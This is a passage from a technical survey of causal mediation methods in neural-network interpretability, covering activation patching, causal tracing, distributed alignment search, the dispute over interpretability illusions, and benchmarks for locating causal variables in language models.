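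- natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The direct effect is the change in the output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the input stays the same but the mediator is set to the value it takes under the new input. Researchers usually average both effects over many inputs.

In medicine, nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)). It would take a patient who has had a vaccine but has the antibodies she would have had without it, so epidemiologists have to estimate this quantity under assumptions. In a network, activation patching computes it:

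1. Run the network on input x′ and save the activations of M.
2. Run it on input x, and overwrite M with the saved activations.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and record the output.

The two inputs should be a counterfactual pair and line up token by token, so that each saved value goes to the matching position. M can be a layer, an attention head or a direction. Whether M represents the concept it is named after is a separate question.

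### Gender bias and factual recall in GPT-2

Jesse Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to gender bias in the GPT-2 language models in 2020. In a prompt such as "The nurse said that", they replaced "nurse" with "man" and measured how the probabilities of "he" and "she" changed. They then treated attention heads and neurons as mediators, and found that most of the indirect effect passed through a small part of the network.

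In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used the same approach to look for the parts of a model that recall facts. Their method, causal tracing, has three runs, which Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, set out before applying it to a model that also accepts speech. The clean run uses a prompt the model completes correctly, such as "The capital of Italy is". The corrupted run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the representation of "Italy". The third run is also corrupted, except that the researcher restores one component to its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that component is

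P(Rome | corrupted, component restored) − P(Rome | corrupted).

Suppose the probability of "Rome" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the restoration. The indirect effect is 0.4, half the total effect of 0.8. Meng and colleagues ran this test on about 1,000 factual statements that GPT2-XL completed correctly. The strongest effects were at the tokens naming the subject, especially in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. They later edited weights in those layers to change the facts the model produced.

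Peter Hase and colleagues tested this step from tracing to editing in 2023 and found that tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit. The traced effects can still be correct, because tracing measures whether restoring an activation brings back the original answer, whereas an edit succeeds if new weights can produce a different one. A layer that contributes little to recalling that Rome is the capital of Italy may still be a good place to write in "Paris", because every later layer receives what it adds. Restoring an activation also shows only that the information passes through that point, and the weights that supplied it may be in earlier layers.

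### When the mediator and the rest of the input interact

Suppose X is 0 or 1, M = X, and

Y = 0.5X + M + XM.

The term XM means that M has a larger effect when X is 1. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs give every value needed.

| Input | Value of M | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0, as usual | 0 |
| X = 0 | 1, patched in | 1 |
| X = 1 | 0, patched in | 0.5 |
| X = 1 | 1, as usual | 2.5 |

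The total effect is 2.5. If the analyst patches the new value of M into the X = 0 run, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the indirect effect is 1 and the mediated share is 40%. If she patches the old value of M into the X = 1 run, the output falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the indirect effect is 2 and the mediated share is 80%.

The two results differ by 1, which is the contribution of XM. This part of the effect appears only when the mediator and the rest of the input have both changed, so it cannot be attributed to either alone. The total effect is the sum of 1 from the mediator alone, 0.5 from the routes that bypass it and 1 from the interaction.

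Researchers call the patch into the X = 0 run denoising, because it restores one component in a corrupted run, as causal tracing does. It shows whether the mediator's new value is enough to produce the effect while everything else stays as it was. The patch into the X = 1 run, called noising, shows how much of the effect would disappear if the mediator alone did not respond to the change.

Restoring a component (denoising) and corrupting it (noising) can give estimates of its share of the effect as far apart as 0% and 100%. If the output is 1 only when two components are both on, restoring just one does nothing, but corrupting either removes the whole effect. If one component is enough, restoring either brings back the whole effect, but corrupting just one does nothing. A developer needs the noising result to disable a behaviour by changing one component, and the denoising result to produce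 the behaviour in a run where it is absent.

"Natural indirect effect" means different things in different papers, so anyone comparing two papers has to check the formulas. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising quantity. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows another convention, in which the term means the noising quantity and the denoising one is called the pure indirect effect.

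To measure how much the choice of direction matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in GPT-2 small in both directions and correlated the two rankings of the heads. The correlation was 0.996 for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, where the paired prompts differ in one word. For completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it was 0.919 when the paired prompt swapped the two names. When the paired prompt differed more, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Most heads have little effect on any one task, so some of the disagreement may be about the order of heads that hardly matter.

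They also show what determines the size of the interaction. If δ_M is the change in the mediator's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, then

interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B,

where H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the remaining computation. In the worked example all three are 1, and so is the interaction. It vanishes if the later layers simply add up what they receive, and it is small if the two prompts are nearly the same. This explains why Vig and colleagues, who assumed that there was no interaction, found similar effects in both directions on sentence pairs that differed in a single pronoun.

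Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by using prompts that differ as little as possible, and can measure what remains by patching in both directions. They should not rely on tests in networks compiled from known programs, a common benchmark for patching methods, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any mediator in 99 of 129 such networks.

### Regression when the researcher only observes the mediator

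Mediation analysis in medicine and psychology usually relies on regression. The researcher sets X, observes M and Y, and fits two equations:

M = aX + error

Y = c′X + bM + error

The product a × b estimates the indirect effect, and c′ estimates the direct effect. The method observes M instead of setting it, so unlike patching, it must assume that M and Y share no unmeasured cause.

Randomising X does not make this assumption true. Suppose a hidden factor U varies from question to question, M = X + U, and Y = X + U. M has no effect on Y, since it does not appear in Y's equation. But M and Y are equal in every record, so the regression gives M a coefficient of 1 and X a coefficient of 0. The estimated share of the effect that passes through M is therefore 100%, when the true share is zero. Patching M would reveal the error, because Y would not change.

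Regression-based mediation is now fairly common in work on language models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when a model declines to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering vector from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it had only a weak preference. Adding and subtracting this vector on 500 other questions moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%.

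They fitted a regression with two mediators to explain the change. The first, the shift in confidence, is the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The second, the shift in policy, is the change in how often the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They report that 67.1% of the effect passed through confidence and 26.2% through policy.

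These percentages add up to 93.3% of the total effect, which was −0.82. The direct effect, which covers all other routes, was −0.32 in the same analysis, or another 39%. The three parts therefore come to −1.09, a third more than the total. This happens because Kumaran and colleagues used logistic regression, in which adding a variable that helps predict the outcome rescales the other coefficients. They acknowledge that the parts do not sum to the total, but say that the relative contributions remain interpretable. If we divide by the sum of the parts instead, confidence accounts for 50%, policy for 20% and other routes for 29%.

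The definition of the confidence mediator is a bigger problem. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had a higher probability than the best real answer. The mediator is the change in the gap between those two probabilities, which makes it nearly the same as the outcome, measured on a finer scale. Any vector that changed the abstention rate must also have changed this gap. The policy mediator comes from curves fitted to the abstentions, so it is not separate from the outcome either.

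Kumaran and colleagues state the assumption that steering and abstention share no unmeasured cause. This is safe because they chose the steering strength, but confidence, the mediator, may still share an unmeasured cause with abstention. They measured each change against the same question without steering, which accounts for stable differences between questions. When they also controlled for difficulty, the share of the effect passing through confidence was 71.0%. Neither adjustment accounts for other things the steering vector changes, such as a preference for the fifth option.

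The paper has better evidence from a test without steering, where the definition of confidence does not involve abstention. GPT-4o first answered the questions with no option to abstain, and the researchers recorded its confidence. When they later offered the option, the probability of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of confidence. The result is observational, although confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. This result and the large effect of steering make it likely that confidence matters, but 67.1% is not a reliable measure of how much.

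### Several mediators at once

An explanation usually names more than one concept, and the concepts may affect one another. The natural indirect effects of separate mediators need not add up to anything meaningful in that case. Epidemiologists therefore use interventional indirect effects, which change one mediator at a time:

IE_j = E[Y(1, M_j(1), others(0)) − Y(1, M_j(0), others(0))].

The input is 1 in both terms, and the other mediators keep the values they would have if the input were 0. The total effect is then the sum of the direct effect, all the IE_j, and a remainder for interactions among the mediators. In observational studies, the researcher draws the mediators' values from their distributions under each condition, so she doesn't need to know which mediator affects which.

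Suppose Y = M₁ + M₂ + M₁M₂, and both mediators change from 0 to 1 with the input. The total effect is 3. Each mediator has an indirect effect of 1, and the remaining 1 comes from the M₁M₂ term. We can instead divide this remainder between the mediators by averaging each one's contribution over the two orders in which they can change. Whichever mediator changes first adds 1 and the other then adds 2, so each gets 1.5. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

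Rountree and colleagues, whose bird classifier credited the wrong feature, use these effects to train a network as well as to evaluate it. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) keeps an existing network up to its last hidden layer and replaces the rest. An encoder turns the hidden layer into one vector per labelled concept, and the vector's length indicates whether the concept is present. A small attention layer then computes the output from these vectors alone. Besides the usual losses for accuracy, training adds penalties to enforce three properties:

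- Sufficiency: the contributions of the concepts that are present, each measured with all other vectors at zero, add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the contributions of all the concepts add up to the network's output, with no interaction left over.
- Necessity: concepts that are absent have no influence. Replacing an absent concept's vector with one typical of its presence leaves the output unchanged.

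"Necessity" is an unusual name for the last property, since the word normally means that an effect disappears without its cause. The property is also in tension with independence, because if contributions add up, switching on an absent concept should change the output by that concept's contribution.

The table shows the share of the measured effect that passed through the concepts labelled as present. The earlier design for the control tasks is another wrapper network, and the one for the birds is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts from concept scores.

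| Task | Earlier design | CCW-Net without the causal penalties | CCW-Net with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling an aircraft | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Driving a simulated car | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Identifying bird species | 41.6% | 91.3% | not trained |

In the aircraft task, two of the four concepts are present at any time, and in the driving task, one of three, so the earlier design did no better than an even spread. It still predicted the concepts with at least 90% accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from the new architecture, which accounts for 38 of the 44.5 points on the aircraft task. The causal penalties add about 6, with confidence intervals that slightly overlap.

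The improvement came with a higher prediction error in the driving task, 0.042 for CCW-Net compared with 0.0015 for the earlier design, although both could complete the track. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the concept labels in the aircraft data, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in that set of experiments. Concept accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary tests would miss the damage.

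When the aircraft switches from climbing to diving, the measure for the aircraft task leaves out the vectors for "climb" and "dive" and calculates how far the other vectors move the output. A high score shows that absent concepts have little effect on the output, but it doesn't show that the effect of climbing passes through "climb" rather than through another concept that is present, such as "lead pursuit".

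The measured effects also concern only CCW-Net. They do not reveal which concepts drove the original network, whose last layers the wrapper replaced.

### Components that compensate for one another

Noising can miss a component that matters if another one takes over. Suppose a primary head P copies a signal from the input, so that P = X. A backup head B supplies 0.8 if the input contains the signal but P does not pass it on, and 0 otherwise. The output is P + B.

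With X = 1, P supplies 1 and B supplies 0. If the analyst sets P to 0, B switches on and the output falls only from 1 to 0.8. She would conclude that P carries 20% of the effect, although P supplied all of it in the original run. Setting only B to 0 changes nothing, so B looks irrelevant, but setting both to 0 removes the whole effect. Denoising gives the right answer for P here, because restoring P in the X = 0 run raises the output from 0 to 1.

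Trained models behave similarly. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that later layers of a language model partly made up for the removal of an earlier one, which they called the Hydra effect. Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that the problem lies in defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. When several components could each produce an output on their own, removing any one of them leaves the output unchanged, so a method based on that definition misses them all.

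One remedy is to hold the backup at its original value while removing the primary. In the example, keeping B at 0 while setting P to 0 lowers the output by the full 1. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) call a component held this way a witness. They tested this on the GPT-2 heads that copy the correct name to the output in the Mary and John task. Corrupting the primary group alone reduced performance by 0.14 on their measure, and corrupting the backup group alone reduced it by 0.74, so the backups seemed more important. When they averaged over sets of witnesses, the primary group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

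The 0.74 is odd if the backups are idle until the primary heads fail, because corrupting an idle component should have no effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes individual backup heads as having low noising effects, which fits the usual account better. The backups may contribute as a group in ordinary runs, or the values patched into them may add a misleading signal. Corrupting more heads can also do less damage. In that paper, corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 4.7, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

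A large model has too many sets of components to test them all, so *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head a score that determines how likely the head is to be selected. At each step, it draws several sets of heads, corrupts all the heads in each set together, and adjusts the scores to favour sets whose corruption does more damage. It starts with large sets, which reveal effects that depend on several heads, then uses smaller sets to distinguish between the heads in the large ones.

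Across five tasks and three models, JuntaLearner with one setting per model scored 0.65 for the damage done by removing its highest-ranked heads, compared with 0.64 for patching each head separately and ranking the heads by the result. Both methods scored 0.59 for how well the selected heads reproduced the behaviour by themselves. Choosing the best settings for each task raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67 and 0.61, but gave it an advantage the simpler method did not have. Holding witnesses fixed during training lowered every score on two of the three models.

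The clearest practical gain was speed. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, training took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head, but on the smaller models training was slower than patching. Compensation does cause errors for individual components, but on these tasks a ranking that ignored it was nearly as good as one that accounted for it.

### Mediators that work in only one format

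Patching results can also depend on how a prompt presents the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examined function vectors, which other researchers had often taken to represent a task such as "give the opposite". To build one, a researcher shows the model examples of the task, patches each attention head's output into a prompt with scrambled examples, and selects the heads that do most to restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of those heads' outputs.

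Opiełka and colleagues built these vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, from three kinds of prompt: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. For the same relation, the vectors from open prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. The researchers then chose heads by a second method, picking those whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation, whatever the format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models they tested, the top five heads from the two methods did not overlap.

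The difference showed up in steering Llama 3.1 70B on a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. A function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts raised the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the same three kinds of prompt raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. Concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the prompts they came from matched the format of the test prompt, but more consistent effects when the formats differed.

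The function vectors did cause the model's answers, but they encoded the format as well as the relation. The concept vectors also changed the answers, so Opiełka and colleagues draw too sharp a line when they conclude that the abstract representations differ from those that drive performance. They selected function-vector heads by patching one head at a time, which can miss heads whose effects overlap.

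Switching prompts from text to speech can also weaken a mediator. Modica and colleagues traced factual recall in SpiritLM, a language model further trained on speech. With written prompts, the indirect effects were nearly identical to those in the text model it was built from. When a synthetic voice spoke the same prompts, the effects around the subject were still detectable but far weaker. The study compared the sizes of the indirect effects, not their shares of the total effect, so some of the drop may come from a smaller total effect of corrupting speech. Either way, a mediated share measured on one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

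### Four tests of a mediator

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, considers where the benefit comes from when a language model reasons before it answers. The source might be the written steps, the hidden states behind them, or merely the extra computation of producing more tokens. The tests for any candidate are precedence, necessity, sufficiency and specificity.

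To satisfy precedence, a mediator must carry the relevant information before the outcome is settled. If a probe can predict the final answer from hidden states before the model writes the step that supposedly produced it, that step is less likely to be the mediator. Satisfying precedence is weak evidence of mediation, because a confounder also comes before the outcome.

A mediator is necessary if the effect shrinks when a researcher removes or corrupts it (the noising test). It is sufficient if the effect appears when she adds the mediator to a run that lacks it (the denoising test). The primary head in the backup example passes the sufficiency test but does poorly on the necessity test, so a mediator that fails one test may be redundant rather than irrelevant.

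Where a study runs these two tests also matters. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a language with little training data, and necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a language with plenty. A set could meet both conditions without being both necessary and sufficient in either language. The paper says it uses the terms only in this operational sense.

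Specificity requires that comparable interventions elsewhere do not have the same effect. For a set of features, the comparison is an equally strong intervention on random or excluded features. For written reasoning, it is an equal amount of computation without the content. Wang cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks, which is evidence against the words being the mediator on those tasks. Wang considers hidden states the best default hypothesis, but many of the studies supporting this view did not hold computation constant.

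A component can also fail on specificity because it serves many tasks. *Slaying the Hydra* checked for this by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended one. On Qwen3-1.7B, for four of five tasks, removing the heads chosen by a widely used gradient-based method disrupted the intended task about as much as removing those chosen by the best methods. But for three of the five, removing the gradient-based method's heads damaged the other tasks more on average than the intended one, making the score negative.

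## Checking that the part intervened on represents the concept

A part of a network can be necessary, sufficient and specific for a behaviour and still represent something other than the concept it is named after. In the restaurant model, a direction labelled "service praise" that actually represented food praise could pass all three tests. To check the label, a researcher needs a hypothesis about the concept's role detailed enough to predict how altering that part should change the output.

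### Interchange interventions

The hypothesis can take the form of a small causal model with the concept as one of its variables. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S₁ and then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), S₁ is 4 and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S₁ is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the causal model on (1, 3, 5) but set S₁ to 9, its value on the second input, the output is 9 + 5 = 14.

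The researcher then makes the matching change in the network, called an interchange intervention. She copies the activations that she thinks carry S₁ from the run on the source, (4, 5, 6), into the run on the base, (1, 3, 5). An output of 14 supports her hypothesis. If the activations carried only the first number, the output would be 12, and if they carried the whole sum, it would be 15. The copying is ordinary activation patching, but a researcher who checked only whether the output changed would count all three results as successes.

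Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the causal model give the same output after matching swaps. If they agree for every variable and every swap, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. A network can perform its task perfectly and still have an IIA below 100%, because it computes the right answers differently from the causal model. Training on such swaps can also lead a network to match a chosen causal model, as it did with the proxy networks for restaurant reviews.

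Suppose a restaurant model gives a positive rating only when a review praises both the food and the service, and the analyst thinks certain activations represent whether the review praises the food. The four kinds of review give 16 pairs of base and source. After a swap, the causal model predicts a positive rating if the source praises the food and the base praises the service. The table shows how often the network would agree with this prediction, depending on what the activations really represent.

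| What the activations carry | Agreement where the rating should change | Agreement where it should stay the same | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food praise | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| The final rating | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Nothing the model uses | 0 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 75% |
| Service praise | 1 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 62.5% |

Activations that do nothing score 75% because most swaps should not change the rating. The analyst should therefore report scores separately for pairs where the swap should change the rating and pairs where it should not. She also needs reviews that praise only the food or only the service, because without them activations that represent service praise would score 100% too.

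### Learning which subspace to swap

A concept may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information, so swapping whole neurons can miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which subspace to swap. In the usual form, described in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), DAS multiplies the activations h by a rotation matrix Q to get coordinates z = Qh, swaps some of these coordinates between source and base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts Q to make the outputs match the causal model's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used to train Q.

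If the subspace is a single direction v of length 1, the swap gives

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

The intervention changes only the component along v. In the original DAS, the researcher has to try different numbers of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation.

The original DAS paper reports perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether two things are equal and one on whether one word entails another. The representation of equality could not be broken down further, but the representation of entailment consisted of smaller representations of the words' identities. So a perfect alignment with an "entailment" variable did not mean that the network stored entailment as a single abstract relation.

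### A swap that creates its own effect

DAS searches for directions that change the output as predicted, but it can find a direction that the network does not use in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a layer has two activations, (a, b). The first, a, is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The output equals b, which is 0 for every input, so a has no influence on the output and the model never uses the concept.

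Now a researcher swaps along v = (1, 1)/√2, from a source with the concept, (1, 0), into a base without it, (−1, 0). The components along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

Swapping along v raises the output from 0 to 1, as if the concept controlled it. But v mixes a, which tracks the concept, with b, which can affect the output. Swapping along a alone sets (a, b) to (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Swapping along b alone changes nothing, because b is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues call directions like a "causally disconnected" and directions like b "dormant".

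They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The variable was whether the name the model should predict comes first or second in the sentence. They ran DAS at two places in layer 8. One was the hidden activations of the feed-forward part, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other was the residual stream, the running sum that later layers receive. The feed-forward part maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything later.

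The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, and how often the model then preferred the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the average preference reversed.

| What the researchers swapped | Feed-forward: reduction | Feed-forward: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
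| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| All the activations | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward part, removing the disconnected component eliminated most of the effect, and swapping all the activations slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect survived both tests. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues could only approximate the connected part there, using the directions read by three attention heads that copy the name to the output.

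They also supported the residual-stream direction with evidence that did not come from DAS. They computed the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, and its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

The feed-forward direction failed a further test. After replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers, the researchers found a direction in it with an even stronger effect on the output. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence of what the layer has learned.

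The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers where tracing had not located it. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a common type of weight edit is close to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost entirely failed. An edit can therefore produce the new answer through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the old one.

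### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, accept most of the measurements but reject the word "illusion".

One of their objections is that the log-odds score can halve without the answer changing. For example, this happens when a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, with the rest on the wrong name. They regard flipping 4% of answers as a failure to find the variable. In their own runs, IIA, the share of answers flipped, was about 4% in the feed-forward part and 70% in the residual stream, so a researcher who relied on it would not have been misled here. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a log-odds score is still useful because several components often contribute to the same task, and three that each lowered the log-odds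 by this much would together flip the answer.

The experiments on facts lacked the warning sign of a low IIA, because the learned directions often changed the answer. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it may fail on every other fact. This is a good reason to require new test cases, but it does not invalidate the results on names, because Makelov and colleagues tested those on different names, objects and sentence templates.

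Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a faithful direction look illusory. Their example is a network from the original paper that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Both sides agree that the third activation carries the signal. The connected part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a swap along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

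That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. The swap formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which they say the original code does, and this restores 100% of the effect. They claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is wrong for this example. The illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, keeps 40% of the effect without rescaling and also 100% with it. So the check cannot distinguish a faithful direction from an illusory one in this network, with or without rescaling, although it can in the two-activation example.

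It is also not enough to check whether a swap produces activations that no input would. No input produces the state (0, 1) in the first example, but no input produces (x, 0, x′) either, and that state results from swapping the faithful third activation.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as part of the model's computation. The feed-forward part might contain two real signals about name position that normally cancel out, and a swap along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues admit this is possible but think it unlikely, because they expect to find such directions in almost any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate. Wu and colleagues consider the directions real facts about distributed representations. Both sides accept that the swap has an effect, but an effect that appears only after the swap doesn't show that the concept drives the output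 in ordinary runs.

The two papers support similar precautions. Researchers can run DAS on the residual stream, test the learned direction on new wording, and compare the effect of swapping activations along that direction with the effect of swapping all of them. They can also trace where the variable first appears. Wu and colleagues found an IIA for name position of about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. This agrees with earlier work that located the signal in those heads. No single head scored above 0%, so searching one head at a time would have missed the signal.

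### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

DAS uses a linear rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form that replaces the rotation with any learnable, invertible function, often called an alignment map. Some of the new coordinates represent the causal model's variables, and the rest hold activity that does not affect behaviour.

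A nonlinear map can find concepts that a rotation misses, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
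- Each layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

Since different inputs produce different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the inputs that the swapped values came from and produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The agreement then comes from the map, so even perfect agreement is no evidence of how the network normally computes its answer.

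In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of vectors and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, IIA fell sharply in the third layer with a linear map but was nearly perfect in every layer with a nonlinear one. The most complex maps exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights. But the theorem did not guarantee success in practice. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes the answer from it. The researchers think the nonlinear map was too small for that algorithm.

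They also used the Mary and John task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align every model perfectly with an algorithm for solving it, even before training, when the weights were random. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. IIA with a linear map followed the model's performance much more closely.

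Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes a high IIA harder to get and more informative, provided that the concept is encoded linearly. Sutter and colleagues say their results suggest linear encoding, but that they cannot justify this intuition formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task. The result for the feed-forward layer with random weights also suggests that using a linear map is not enough to show that the part represents the concept.

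A further restriction is to test the map on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the nonlinear map had low IIA, so it had learned something specific to the training names. A researcher can also report IIA for maps of increasing complexity and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. A high score on the untrained copy would show that the map could account for the result without anything the network learned in training. Control tasks address the same problem for probes.

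### Benchmarks for locating variables

Benchmarks let researchers compare these methods on variables chosen in advance. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can separate an entity's attributes, such as a city's country and language, in Llama2-7B. A good method changes the target attribute without changing the others, so replacing all the model's information about the city should not count as a success. A version of DAS trained on several objectives at once performed best among five families of methods.

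*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One track evaluates circuits, and the other evaluates how well methods locate causal variables. Entrants in the second track submit a location in the network and a way of converting its activations into features (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The benchmark intervenes on the features for a variable and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

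Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best on this track, and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage because it is trained on the kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features without reference to the task. The comparison is still useful to anyone who has a causal model and wants to locate one of its variables.

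In the later shared task, methods with nonlinear components brought substantial improvements. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, some of this gain may have come from the expressive power of the map rather than from finding nonlinear representations. Scores on untrained models would help to separate the two.

The "known answer" in such a benchmark is the behaviour its causal model predicts. Nobody has established independently that a trained language model computes every variable in that causal model. A low score can therefore mean that the method missed a variable or that the language model solves the task without it.

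### When nobody has named the concept

DAS and these benchmarks require someone to propose the right variable. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) instead try to infer the mediating concepts from differences in a model's behaviour. Their method needs neither concept labels nor the matched pairs of texts that sparse shift autoencoders require.

In their example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers "yes" for lawyers and doctors and "no" for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, it answers "yes" more often if the person is a man. Sorting the biographies by the probability of "yes" gives four groups: high-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, women in medium-income occupations, and low-income occupations. The two middle groups differ only in gender,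 so comparing them should reveal gender's influence even if nobody has thought to look for it.

The method assumes that a few hidden concepts z account for the behaviour, so the input gives no further information about the group once z is known. It also assumes that

P(group c | z) is proportional to exp(w_c·z),

where w_c is a list of weights for group c. Finally, every concept must be the only one that needs to change to move at least some inputs from one particular group to another. Gender meets this condition for the two middle groups, and occupation meets it for the high-income and low-income groups.

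A small network compresses the language model's final activations into a few numbers. It is trained so that these numbers predict the group, and so that each pair of groups has examples that differ in only one number. Each number must be the one that differs for at least one pair. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues prove that predicting the groups recovers the concepts only up to mixing, rescaling and shifting. Adding the requirement that examples differ in only one number recovers each concept separately, but not the concepts' order or scale.

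The first test of the method used artificial data with two or three known concepts. The method's disentanglement score, which is 1 if each learned number captures only one concept, was between 0.89 and 1.00. Two versions without the condition on single changes scored at most 0.54.

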